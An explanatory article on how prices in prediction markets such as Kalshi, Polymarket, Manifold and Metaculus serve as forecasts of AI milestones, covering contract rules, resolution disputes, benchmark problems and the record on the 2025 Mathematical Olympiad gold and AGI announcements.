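# Prediction markets and financial prices as forecasts of AI milestones

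## How does a market price become a forecast?

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Because the payout is fixed, the price looks like a probability, and newspapers and investors now routinely read it as one. In contracts about artificial intelligence, traders bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month, on when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person), and on when the AI companies will list their shares. People also infer forecasts of AI progress from share and bond prices, which are much older and which nobody designed for forecasting AI.

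In late November 2026, traders on Kalshi, an American exchange, put the chance that OpenAI would announce a stock-market listing by June 2027 at about 28%, according to Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026). Rounding the contract's price to 30 cents keeps the arithmetic easy.

Someone who buys at 30 cents makes 70 cents if the announcement comes in time and loses 30 cents if it does not. If the buyer thinks the probability is p, the expected profit before fees is p × $1 − $0.30, which is positive whenever p is above 30%. Someone who thinks the probability is 40% expects to make 10 cents on each contract. Someone who thinks it is 20% can buy the opposite claim, a "No", for 70 cents. They think the "No" has an 80% chance of paying $1, so they also expect to make 10 cents. People who think the price is too low therefore have a reason to buy, people who think it is too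 high have a reason to sell, and their orders move the price until the two sides balance.

In a standard textbook model, the price settles at the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. The model assumes that every trader maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, which means that an extra dollar matters less to a trader the more dollars they already have. A trader with wealth w and belief p, facing a price π, will then want to hold w(p − π) / (π(1 − π)) contracts, where a negative number means a bet on No. Every Yes needs a No on the other side, so these holdings must add up to zero, which happens only when π equals the weighted average. If people with three quarters of the money think the probability is 20% and people with the remaining quarter think it is 60%, the price is 30 cents, though nobody in the market believes 30%. Traders with a different attitude to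 risk would produce a somewhat different average. This is one reason to call the number read off the price a market-implied probability, and to leave open for now how close it comes to the true probability.

News also moves the price. The OpenAI contract stood above 50% at the start of November, then fell to about 28% after OpenAI's rival Anthropic went public and Anthropic's shares dropped almost 30% from their first-day peak. Teleborsa thought the fall in Anthropic's shares, together with a wider sell-off in technology shares, probably caused the contract's drop. A contract on the same announcement with a later deadline, October 2027, stood at 50%. Subtracting the earlier contract's price from the later one's gives a probability of about 22% that the announcement comes between the two deadlines. With contracts for enough deadlines, a reader can build a full forecast of timing this way.

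### Origins

The argument for trusting such numbers is older than the exchanges. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices pool scattered, local knowledge better than a central planner could. In his example, when a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users everywhere economise without needing to know why. Any forecast in the price of tin is incidental, but in 1990 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed trading "idea futures", contracts designed to produce forecasts. A decade later he proposed "futarchy", a form of government that would use markets to judge whether policies work. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars published a statement supporting prediction markets as an aid to public and private decisions.

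Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current internal prediction market and was later chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus, retells this history in Asterisk (2026) as one of the optimists. But by his own count, sports betting makes up roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi, while sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% on Polymarket, its main rival.

### Order books and quoted prices

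Traders set the prices on both exchanges. According to Polymarket's user guide, a price first appears when one person offers, say, 60 cents for a Yes and another offers 40 cents for a No. Since the two offers add up to $1, the exchange takes the dollar and issues one contract of each kind. After that, an order book lists all the open offers. The highest price that anyone will pay is the bid, the lowest that anyone will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 cents, Polymarket displays the midpoint, 37%, although a buyer would pay 40 cents and a seller would get 34. If the spread is wider than 10 cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old.

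The percentage a prediction market displays can be the midpoint of a wide gap between the bid and the ask. In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed 65.5% for a value between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion. A Yes cost 68.3 cents and a No cost 37.3 cents. Buying a No at 37.3 cents amounts to selling a Yes at 62.7 cents, so the bid was 62.7 cents and the midpoint 65.5. That spread is tolerable. But for a value between $2.00 trillion and $2.25 trillion, the page showed 7% when a Yes cost 11.1 cents, more than three times the bid of 3.2 cents. This pattern seems to be general. Dubach's *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, which uses two months of Polymarket order-book data, found much wider quoted spreads on low-probability outcomes. It is therefore hard to tell from the displayed percentage whether traders give a remote AI milestone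 a 3% or a 10% chance.

Some markets instead use an automated market maker, a formula that always sets a price and raises it a little with each purchase, so traders don't have to wait for someone to take the other side. In the best-known version, Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, the sponsor of a yes/no market that opens at 50% can lose at most b × ln 2 dollars, where b is a number the sponsor picks. A larger b increases the possible loss and makes the price move less with each trade.

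### Four kinds of number

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges. In October 2026, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month and Anthropic a 23% chance, and Meta's chance rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it released new models (吳, 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*). Other contracts run for years. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page where users of a crypto wallet can trade Kalshi's contracts, showed a 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

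People on Manifold trade with play money, so they risk their reputation but not their savings. Unlike users of the real-money exchanges, they can also write their own questions. Manifold therefore has a far wider range of AI questions, many with very little staked on them. On the question *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, a single order for 500 units of play money moved the price from 23% to 15%.

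The Information compared real-money and play-money forecasts about AGI that covered different events and periods. In its report, the real-money markets Kalshi and Polymarket gave an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year, while Manifold, which uses play money, gave even odds that AGI would arrive before 2036. An announcement by one company is a different event from the arrival of AGI, and the two time spans differ by about a decade. The forecasts could both be right, or both wrong, and comparing them would not show which.

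Metaculus is a forecasting site, not a market. Forecasters submit probabilities, which the site combines and scores, but they don't trade. They earn reputation and some prize money. A Metaculus employee, commenting on Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, said the prize pool for Metaculus's tournament on jobs and automation was $35,000. Because forecasters stake no money, they can answer a question about 2040 without tying up funds until then. But a forecaster who is sure the crowd is wrong cannot back that view with more money.

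People also use financial proxies, which are assets whose terms don't mention a milestone but whose prices they read as evidence about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) cites an estimate, based on the price of Confederate bonds in early 1863, that investors gave the South a 42% chance of winning the American Civil War. Getting that figure from a bond price requires a model of what the bond would be worth after a victory and after a defeat. The rules of an event contract fix both values in advance, at $1 and $0, but someone using the price of a chip maker's shares or a government bond has to estimate them, and the forecast's accuracy depends on those estimates.

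### Calibration and the Brier score

One test of a market price as a forecast is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events priced at 70 cents should happen about 70% of the time. A single outcome is weak evidence of calibration. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* lists some embarrassing misses from 2026, including a Brazilian presidential candidate who lost after being priced at roughly 80% and a candidate in a Wisconsin primary who lost at 95%. But if prices are well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 favourites priced at 80% should lose. A calibration test therefore has to include all the contracts at a given price, even those where the favourite won and the result got no news coverage.

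The second test is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters gave AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, about a 30% chance of beating the professional player Fan Hui. AlphaGo won, so the forecast's score is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. If it had lost, the score would have been (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Because the error is squared, a forecaster who believes the probability is p gets the best expected score by stating p, and gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

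Two sets of prices can be equally well calibrated but have different Brier scores. If ten contracts all trade at 30 cents and three pay out, the prices are perfectly calibrated and the Brier score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. Suppose better-informed traders instead price five of the contracts at 60 cents and five at zero, and all three payouts fall among the first five. These prices are also perfectly calibrated, but the score improves to 0.12 because the traders have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

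Hard questions produce worse accuracy scores than easy ones, so comparing two sites' scores means little unless they asked much the same questions. Schwarz, in Asterisk, found too little overlap to compare the real-money exchanges with Manifold and Metaculus. Scores also depend on when the prices are taken, because prices move towards $0 or $1 as the answer becomes obvious. Schwarz used prices from 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled.

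### When does 30 cents mean 30%?

Five conditions have to hold, at least roughly, and AI contracts can fail every one of them.

For a market price to work as a forecast, some of the traders must be well informed, and on technical questions they may not be. In August 2026, bids on Kalshi implied about a 60% chance that Anthropic would lead the coding table of LiveBench, a public test of AI models, at the end of the year. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) quotes an eight-member panel that gave Anthropic 35% and had OpenAI slightly ahead, so at least one of the two estimates for Anthropic was well off.

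There must also be enough money in the market to make correcting a bad price worthwhile. According to Empiricrafting, thin markets stay thin because informed people avoid them, since spreads are wide and a trader cannot get in or out without moving the price. Schwarz's figures in Asterisk only partly support the link between money and accuracy. Heavier trading was associated with greater accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, but he found no statistically significant link in shorter ones. The AI markets he counted were a few dozen on which lab would have the top model, and they had drawn $25 million in total.

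Resolution is the decision, under a contract's written rules, on whether the event happened. If those rules are unclear, the price reflects traders' guesses about that decision as well as about the event. Kalshi's AGI contracts pay if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there". A trader could be right about the technology and still lose money, depending on whether a president's personal opinion counts as an announcement by the company.

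For a market price to work as a forecast, traders must lose little by waiting for the payout. When a contract settles years from now, they may leave a wrong price uncorrected because their money could earn interest elsewhere.

Finally, a dollar must be worth the same to the trader whether or not the event happens. This is roughly true for an election in a distant country. But a person who expects advanced AI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, has little use for a dollar that arrives only in that case, and will pay less for the contract than the probability they assign to the event. A person who fears losing their job to AI may pay more, as a kind of insurance.

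## Which AI contracts are traded, and what makes them pay?

Traders put far more money on AI questions that settle within weeks than on the questions people argue about, such as whether a company has achieved AGI. As of June 2026, they had traded $3.15 million on whether Nvidia, the chip maker, would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the month, and $1.82 million on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model by then. In contrast, 504 people had traded $78,000 on Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, whose page also lists the two larger figures. The Information reported nearly $10 million of bets in one week on a new OpenAI model.

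A contract's payout rules determine what its price forecasts. A buyer who wants to bet on powerful AI can only buy a claim on a leaderboard position, a press release or a published statistic. The buyer therefore faces what traders call basis risk, the risk that the payout won't match the outcome they wanted to forecast or insure against.

### Six kinds of contract

A best-model contract pays if the chosen company's model tops a named public ranking at a set time. Polymarket's contracts for the end of 2026 use Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Kalshi's coding contract uses LiveBench, a set of tests whose questions change regularly so that models cannot memorise the answers. The Kalshi contract pays if the chosen company has the highest coding average at 10 a.m. New York time on 31 December.

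Release contracts pay if a company makes a model available by a listed date. Polymarket's *OpenAI's Astra released by…?* (2026) covered the model OpenAI launched in September as GPT-6 Astra. It paid only if the general public could use the model. In mid-August, traders gave a 13% chance of release by 31 August, 40% by 15 September and 78% by 30 September.

Other contracts pay on a benchmark score. Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* (2026) offered four thresholds, from 1550 (priced at 32%) to 1700 (10%). A narrower contract depends on Astra's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. Orrery (2026), a site that follows Polymarket's prices, showed it at 24 cents in mid-August, with no recent trades. The contract settles on the next Astra model that the exam's maintainers add to their results page, so a weaker variant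 could decide the outcome if they list it first.

Contracts on AGI pay when a company announces AGI. Besides the OpenAI contracts, Kalshi has one that covers any company. In June 2026, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* showed this contract at 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031.

Contracts on company events, such as stock-market listings and valuations, attract more money than contracts on AGI. A later section covers contracts on computing prices and unlisted companies, along with AI shares. Almost no real-money contracts cover the economic effects of AI. The fullest set, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"…?*, uses play money and covers 17 measures of the economy in February 2029.

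| Type | Example | Price | Date of price (2026) | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | Google, end of October (吳) | 70% | mid-October | $1.82 million on Anthropic alone in the June contract |
| Release date | Astra public by 30 September (Polymarket) | 78% | mid-August | $161,418 across all dates |
| Benchmark score | Any model at 1550 on Arena by 31 December (Polymarket) | 32% | May | $89,683 across all scores |
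| AGI announcement | OpenAI, before 2027 (Polymarket) | 14% | May | $68,632 |
| Company event | Anthropic worth $1.50–1.75 trillion on listing (Polymarket) | 65.5% | early November | $319,365 across all ranges |
| Economic effects | US unemployment at most 18% in February 2029 (Manifold) | 89% | April | about 46,000 units of play money across 17 conditions |

### The "best" model

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, gets two answers from models whose names are hidden, and votes for the better one, according to Contrary Research's *LMArena*. Arena turns these votes into scores like chess ratings. The formula for such ratings implies that a model d points ahead of another wins a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests.

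A best-model contract pays the full dollar on the leader however small its lead, and the gaps at the top are small. In the last full week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1527 points, and the tenth-place model had 1501 (IT之家, 2026, *AI 大模型周榜*). A gap of 26 points means voters would prefer the leader to the tenth-place model about 54% of the time.

A vote also records which answer somebody preferred, which may have little to do with whether the model can do difficult work. Google held the first three places in that week's text table, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on Arena's separate table for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). It had also passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits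 Cyber Model*. TheZvi, in *AI #197*, called OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra "the latest frontier model" in early December but was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. So Polymarket's traders may have thought highly of OpenAI's models even when they gave it less than a 1% chance of having the best model at the end of October, because that bet depended on one table.

Even within the text table, a contract's rules have to specify which scores count. Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, and Arena can adjust its scores for this, which it calls style control. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* lists a contract for December 2025 that used the adjusted scores. Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, for 2026, uses the unadjusted ones. With the same votes, a company whose models write long, tidy answers could rank first on the unadjusted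 scores but not on the adjusted ones.

Ties matter because the scores are close. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* allows only one winner, and its last tie-break is alphabetical order, which puts Google ahead of xAI. In the contract on companies with a "#1" model, a company that ties for first place also qualifies. IT之家 printed estimates of 1527 plus or minus 10 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 1512 plus or minus 6 for Meta's Muse Wonder, in fourth place, so the two ranges overlap slightly. If a ranking treats overlapping scores as tied, Meta could share first place, while a contract that uses the score alone would pay on Google only.

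The "#1" contract also covers the whole period up to the deadline, so several companies can win in turn, and the prices need not add up to 100%. In May 2026 they added up to 250% across 14 companies. Some of that excess probably came from thin trading. Polymarket showed Alibaba at 9% before anyone had traded it, and Baidu at 9% after $102 of trading.

Even the best model can also miss a contract's deadline, because Arena lists a new model only after enough people have voted on it. An outstanding model released on 28 December may not be listed in time. If Arena is offline on the day of the deadline, Polymarket delays settling the best-model contract, and if Arena has closed permanently, Polymarket uses another source. Polymarket also delays settling the contract on Arena scores during a temporary failure, but settles it as "No" if the table disappears permanently, so the price of that contract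 partly reflects the small chance of this happening.

Kalshi's LiveBench contract also offers claims on only nine companies, and all nine claims pay nothing if another company wins. In August 2026 a model from Abacus.AI, which was not one of the nine, ranked fifth on the coding table. The expert panel quoted by 商傳媒 estimated a 9.5% chance that an unlisted company would win. On that estimate, someone who bought one claim on each of the nine companies could expect to get back 90.5 cents instead of a dollar.

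### A company says it has AGI

Kalshi's any-company contract pays if a company officially announces that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, even if nobody has tested the system. The statement must be explicit, so phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" don't count. It must appear in company material, a regulatory filing or one of the listed news outlets. Almost any company qualifies if at least two of the listed news organisations have covered its finances or its business.

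A medium-sized start-up seeking publicity could therefore make this contract pay at any time. This may be one reason the price for any company before 2030 was 71% in June, whereas Kalshi's traders had given OpenAI alone 44% in April. A company with a very capable system could also keep quiet because it feared regulators or thought the word had lost its meaning.

OpenAI has had financial reasons both to announce AGI and to avoid announcing it. Under its earlier deal with Microsoft, its revenue-sharing payments would have ended once it was judged to have reached AGI, so an announcement might have saved it a great deal of money but started a dispute with its largest partner. According to Tech Trenches, the companies agreed in April 2026 that the payments would run through 2030 regardless of technological progress. This agreement may have changed the chance of an announcement even though no AI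 system had improved.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September shows how fine the distinctions in these rules can be. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave his personal opinion that AGI had arrived and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also quotes him as expecting that people will one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model.

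Under Kalshi's wording, the case for "Yes" looks weak because the remark describes an era rather than a company's achievement, and a remark that begins "for me personally" is hard to call official. Polymarket's contract is looser. It pays if "OpenAI or an official representative" announces that the company has created AGI, and a company president is presumably a representative. The same remark could therefore settle Polymarket's contract but leave Kalshi's open. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also declared that AGI was here (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). That helps a buyer of the any-company contract only if Huang meant that Nvidia, or some other company speaking for itself, had built it.

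### Who decides?

On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether the event meets the rules. Polymarket leaves disputes to owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that owners stake their coins and vote, and that those on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners. Each voter therefore wants to vote with the majority, and the true answer is the most obvious one to agree on. Owners also have a longer-term reason to vote honestly, because the coin loses value if people stop trusting the votes.

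This usually works, but it failed on a contract about a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine, when people who held "Yes" forced a vote while Polymarket's staff were away. An employee recommended "No" with two minutes left, too late to change the result. Polymarket then switched its recommendation to "Yes", and the final vote was 99% for "Yes".

Honest disagreement about what words mean is much more common than this, and more relevant to AGI. Traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that most news organisations declined to call a suit, and the voters ruled "No". Over the following months journalists began to call it a suit, and the voters changed sides several times before settling on "No" again. Polymarket's AGI contract also relies partly on a consensus of news reports, so its voters could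 face the same problem if journalists gradually start calling the newest models AGI.

"Released" is no easier to define. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a dispute over whether Polymarket's own American exchange had gone "live" when it opened to a small group of testers. AI companies now launch models in much the same way. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations before paying ChatGPT users. If a contract required access for the general public by a deadline between those two dates, it would resolve to Yes only if the first group counted as the general public.

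### Metaculus's four tests

Metaculus tries to avoid the word AGI by replacing it with a list of tests. Its question on the first "weakly general" AI system resolves when somebody publicly shows that a single system can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell a machine from a person) of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots;
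- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to;
- do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 of its rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

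The system must also be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game.

These tests are far more concrete than a press release, but they have their own problems. The question cannot resolve until a system has passed all four, and one test may delay it only because nobody cares about that test. AI companies earn nothing by teaching their best models to play a game from 1984 under a time limit. The condition on training data is a worse problem, because companies train their models on enormous amounts of internet text and rarely publish what was in it, so an outsider can hardly check that a model has seen fewer than ten old SAT papers. A system could prove new theorems and still fail to resolve the question. An engineer could also build a system that passes these four tests and does little else, and the question would resolve "Yes" even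 though users would not recognise the system as general.

Careful Metaculus forecasters will predict when the question's criteria will be documented as met, as well as when the technology will arrive. The median date is then later than the date at which they expect AI to become weakly general in the ordinary sense, but outsiders can't tell from the median how much later.

### When the benchmark changes

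A contract on a benchmark score looks safer, because a number is a number. The events of 2026 suggest otherwise.

GPT-6 Astra launched with two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that tests how efficiently a system picks up new skills. According to Live Science, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles to a model and passes back its moves, and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers could not use. If a contract had paid $1 for Astra reaching 90% on ARC-AGI-3 without naming the harness, holders of "Yes" and "No" could each have cited a real score to claim the payout. Even if the higher score had counted, buyers would have learnt less than they hoped. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, noted that its closed puzzles, which always respond the same way to the same move, leave out much of the real world's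 complexity.

Errors in a benchmark can affect whether a contract pays. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research institute. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across the whole collection. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. A hypothetical 2025 contract on a model scoring 90% in that tier might never have paid out on the old set, because a model can't match a wrong answer key unless it makes the same mistake. Astra scored about 98% on the new set. The payout would therefore depend on whether the contract followed the correction, even though the model's ability is the same in both cases.

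Kalshi's LiveBench rules ignore any revision after the deadline. This allows quick payment, but it can make an error permanent. Astral Codex Ten describes a Kalshi contract on the size of the Oscars audience that paid based on the first figure in the *New York Times*. The paper printed a higher figure the next day, but Kalshi did not change the result.

SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing real software bugs, and for a long time it was the usual measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped supporting it and published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems had faulty tests that rejected correct fixes. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. These flaws push a contract's payout in opposite directions, because faulty tests lower a capable model's score while prior exposure raises the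 score of a model that has only remembered the answer. A contract still open when OpenAI dropped the benchmark would have had another problem, because OpenAI's best new models might never get an official score.

### A bet on ordinary statistics

In February 2026, Freddie deBoer, an essayist who doubts that AI will transform the economy soon, offered a bet to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and takes the possibility much more seriously. DeBoer would win if 17 statements about the American economy were all true on 14 February 2029, and lose if any were false. Settling the bet would require neither a benchmark nor a definition of AGI.

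The statements set wide limits on what counts as normal. Unemployment must be no higher than 18%. Compared with February 2026, inflation-adjusted output must be no more than 30% lower or 35% higher, and the S&P 500 share index no more than 60% lower or 225% higher. Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers must not have fallen by more than 45%, and no occupational category in the official statistics may have lost half its jobs.

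Manifold's traders priced each of the 17 statements separately. In April 2026 most stood between 85% and 92%, but the limit on productivity growth was at 78% and the one on any single occupation was at 71%. For deBoer to win, all 17 must hold. If they were independent, his chance would be the product of the prices, or about 8%. But they are plainly not independent, since a collapse in office work would break several limits at once, and a quiet three years would break none. His chance can't exceed that of the least likely statement, so based on these prices it could be anything up to 71%, and a forecast of the wager would need a contract on all 17 together.

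The individual prices may also be poor estimates of probability. Taken literally, the 89% price on unemployment implies an 11% chance that more than 18% of American workers will be unemployed, a rate not seen since the Great Depression. Manifold's traders may believe that, but it seems at least as likely that few of them are willing to tie up play money until 2029 to push a price from 89% to 97%.

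DeBoer's approach removes the argument over what AGI means, and official statisticians will publish most of the numbers whatever happens in AI. But basis risk remains. A war or a banking crisis could push unemployment past 18% even if AI had no effect, and deBoer would lose. AI could also become extremely capable by 2029 while firms were still working out how to use it, and he would win. The wager is a forecast of economic upheaval, and it is evidence about AI only to the extent that one expects AI to be the main cause of any upheaval.

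### Why there are so few, and who might pay for more

Long-term contracts on AI capabilities and jobs are the ones that students, employers and governments could use. Empiricrafting proposes contracts on employment and wages in each occupation one, two and five years ahead. It also proposes contracts on ARC-AGI-3 or on the "coffee test" of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. If traders expected rapid progress on the tests but little change in jobs, the gap would be a forecast of how slowly firms adopt AI.

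People trade to make a profit or to insure themselves, and so far neither motive has been strong enough to generate much trading in AI contracts. The long wait for a payout deters speculators, and firms have shown little interest in insuring against AI's effects on the labour market. The exchanges have little reason to change that, since they make good money from sport. An Empiricrafting reader called Metaculus's $35,000 prize pool for forecasts about jobs tiny, noting that a single professional match of the computer game Dota 2 had drawn $1 million on Polymarket that day.

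Empiricrafting's answer is to have a sponsor, perhaps an AI company or a charitable donor, pay for the market. The sponsor could offer to buy and sell at posted prices itself, but it would then be left holding whatever positions the other traders didn't want. Empiricrafting prefers to have the sponsor deposit money, which the exchange pays out to traders whose offers narrow the spread or add to the quantity available. These traders still risk their own capital on the price, unlike economists who are paid to answer researchers' surveys. Polymarket already allows this kind of sponsorship. Empiricrafting acknowledges that it is unclear how much money a useful price would require.

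They also set four tests for a contract worth sponsoring:

- Verifiability: anyone can check the result. A contract on whether AI *caused* sales of Cheerios, the breakfast cereal, to double fails, because nobody can observe the cause.
- Stability: somebody will go on publishing the same figure, measured in the same way, until the contract ends.
- Robustness to gaming: the quantity is too large for a trader to move. A rich trader could distort the sales of one product but not national employment in a large occupation.
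- Attention: enough people care to trade.

Most of the AI contracts now on offer attract attention but do badly on the middle two criteria. Arena is a private company's website, and an AI company can tune a model to please its voters. An AGI announcement is even easier to manipulate because the AI company writes it. Official employment figures are hard to manipulate, but contracts on unemployment have not attracted traders so far.

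Empiricrafting proposes to settle its contracts on a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey that covers about 830 occupations. Each year's estimates draw on three years of responses, and the Bureau advises caution in comparing one year with another. If half the country's bookkeepers lost their jobs in a single year, the next estimate would show only part of the fall, and a one-year contract might not pay.

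One reader raised a different objection, that if a handful of large sponsors hold similar views, the market could show a narrow spread and heavy trading and still add no information. This seems too strong as a criticism of sponsorship in general, since the sponsor only pays for the trading, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can take the money on offer and bet against it. But AI companies would probably choose which questions to sponsor, and their employees and admirers might be the first to trade. Sponsorship also makes the price harder for outsiders to judge. A narrow spread is ordinarily some evidence that traders with different information have competed over the price, but in a sponsored market the spread may be narrow only because the sponsor paid for it.

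## How well have prices predicted AI milestones?

Market prices have a short and mixed record on AI milestones. Traders rightly doubted that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025. But they put the chance of a mathematics result below 50% about a week before two companies achieved it, and they expected faster progress on FrontierMath than the models made.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, AI models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Each scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the gold-medal threshold. Google entered officially and the organisers certified its result. OpenAI did not enter but tested its model on the same problems, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported.

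Since at least 2021, people had been forecasting whether an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad. In February 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano publicly recorded a disagreement with another researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. A Manifold market based on their disagreement, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, had about 2,900 participants by July 2025.

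At first the price rose with the news. It jumped by at least 20 percentage points in summer 2024, when DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal level, and climbed further as OpenAI's reasoning models improved. One trader on Manifold called the rise to 85% "a pretty crazy vibeshift compared to a year ago". In spring 2025 the price was still about 82%.

By 12 July the price had dropped to 45%. The sceptics had some good arguments. DeepMind's system had needed days in 2024, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. The system had also failed on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Traders in a smaller market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, pointed out that leading language models had scored below 5% on the proof-based contest that helps select the American team. Google's Gemini 2.5 later scored about 25% on it,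 which was still far from gold. It is unclear which of these arguments, if any, caused the price to fall.

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and Google followed two days later. The 82% forecast has a Brier score of 0.03, while the 45% forecast has a score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The forecast became less accurate over two more months of trading, although prices normally become more accurate as the result approaches. The smaller market also fell before the result, from 69% to 52%.

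One possible reason is that almost nobody had the decisive information yet, and a market can only combine what its traders know. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had used recently developed techniques and that the result surprised even many of his colleagues, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

Luck also affected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Had the organisers set one more problem that hard, the same two models would probably have missed gold, and 45% would have looked too high. A price near 50% may therefore have been reasonable.

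Real-money traders were more doubtful than Manifold's, and they won their bets largely because of the rules for settling them. Before the contest, one Manifold user noted that "money markets" stood at about 30% when Manifold stood at about 70%. The largest such contract was probably Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, with 929 traders and $1 million of trading. It was to be settled using the websites of two AI mathematics prizes, and a gold-level score from a company's private model did not meet the prizes' requirements. Yes traded at a tenth of a cent at the end, although two models had reached the gold threshold months earlier.

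Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) also resolved No, because outsiders could not use either model before the exam. Two questions about AI's performance on the same exam therefore resolved Yes and two resolved No, depending on their wording. Polymarket offered the contract again for 2026 with the same two websites as sources. In June 2026, Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* priced Yes at 82 cents, but 99 traders had traded only about $6,000.

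### No AGI announcement in 2025

Traders did better on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025. Early that year, prices implied a 27% chance on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi. OpenAI made no such announcement, so the Brier scores are 0.07 and 0.06.

The IMO gold medals that year seem to have had little lasting effect on the prices of the AGI contracts, though the news could easily have misled traders, who had to predict what a company would announce. Christiano had written in 2022 that an IMO gold would be significant evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The Information later reported prices of 11% to 15% for an announcement in the following year, roughly half the earlier odds for a year ahead. Shortly before that report, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had said that an AI able to learn as well as a person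 was 5 to 20 years away.

Some of this success would have come without any insight. Suppose traders give an announcement a 27% chance over twelve months and think it equally likely in each month, given that it hasn't happened yet. If 11 months pass without an announcement, the chance that remains is

1 − 0.73^(1/12) ≈ 2.6%

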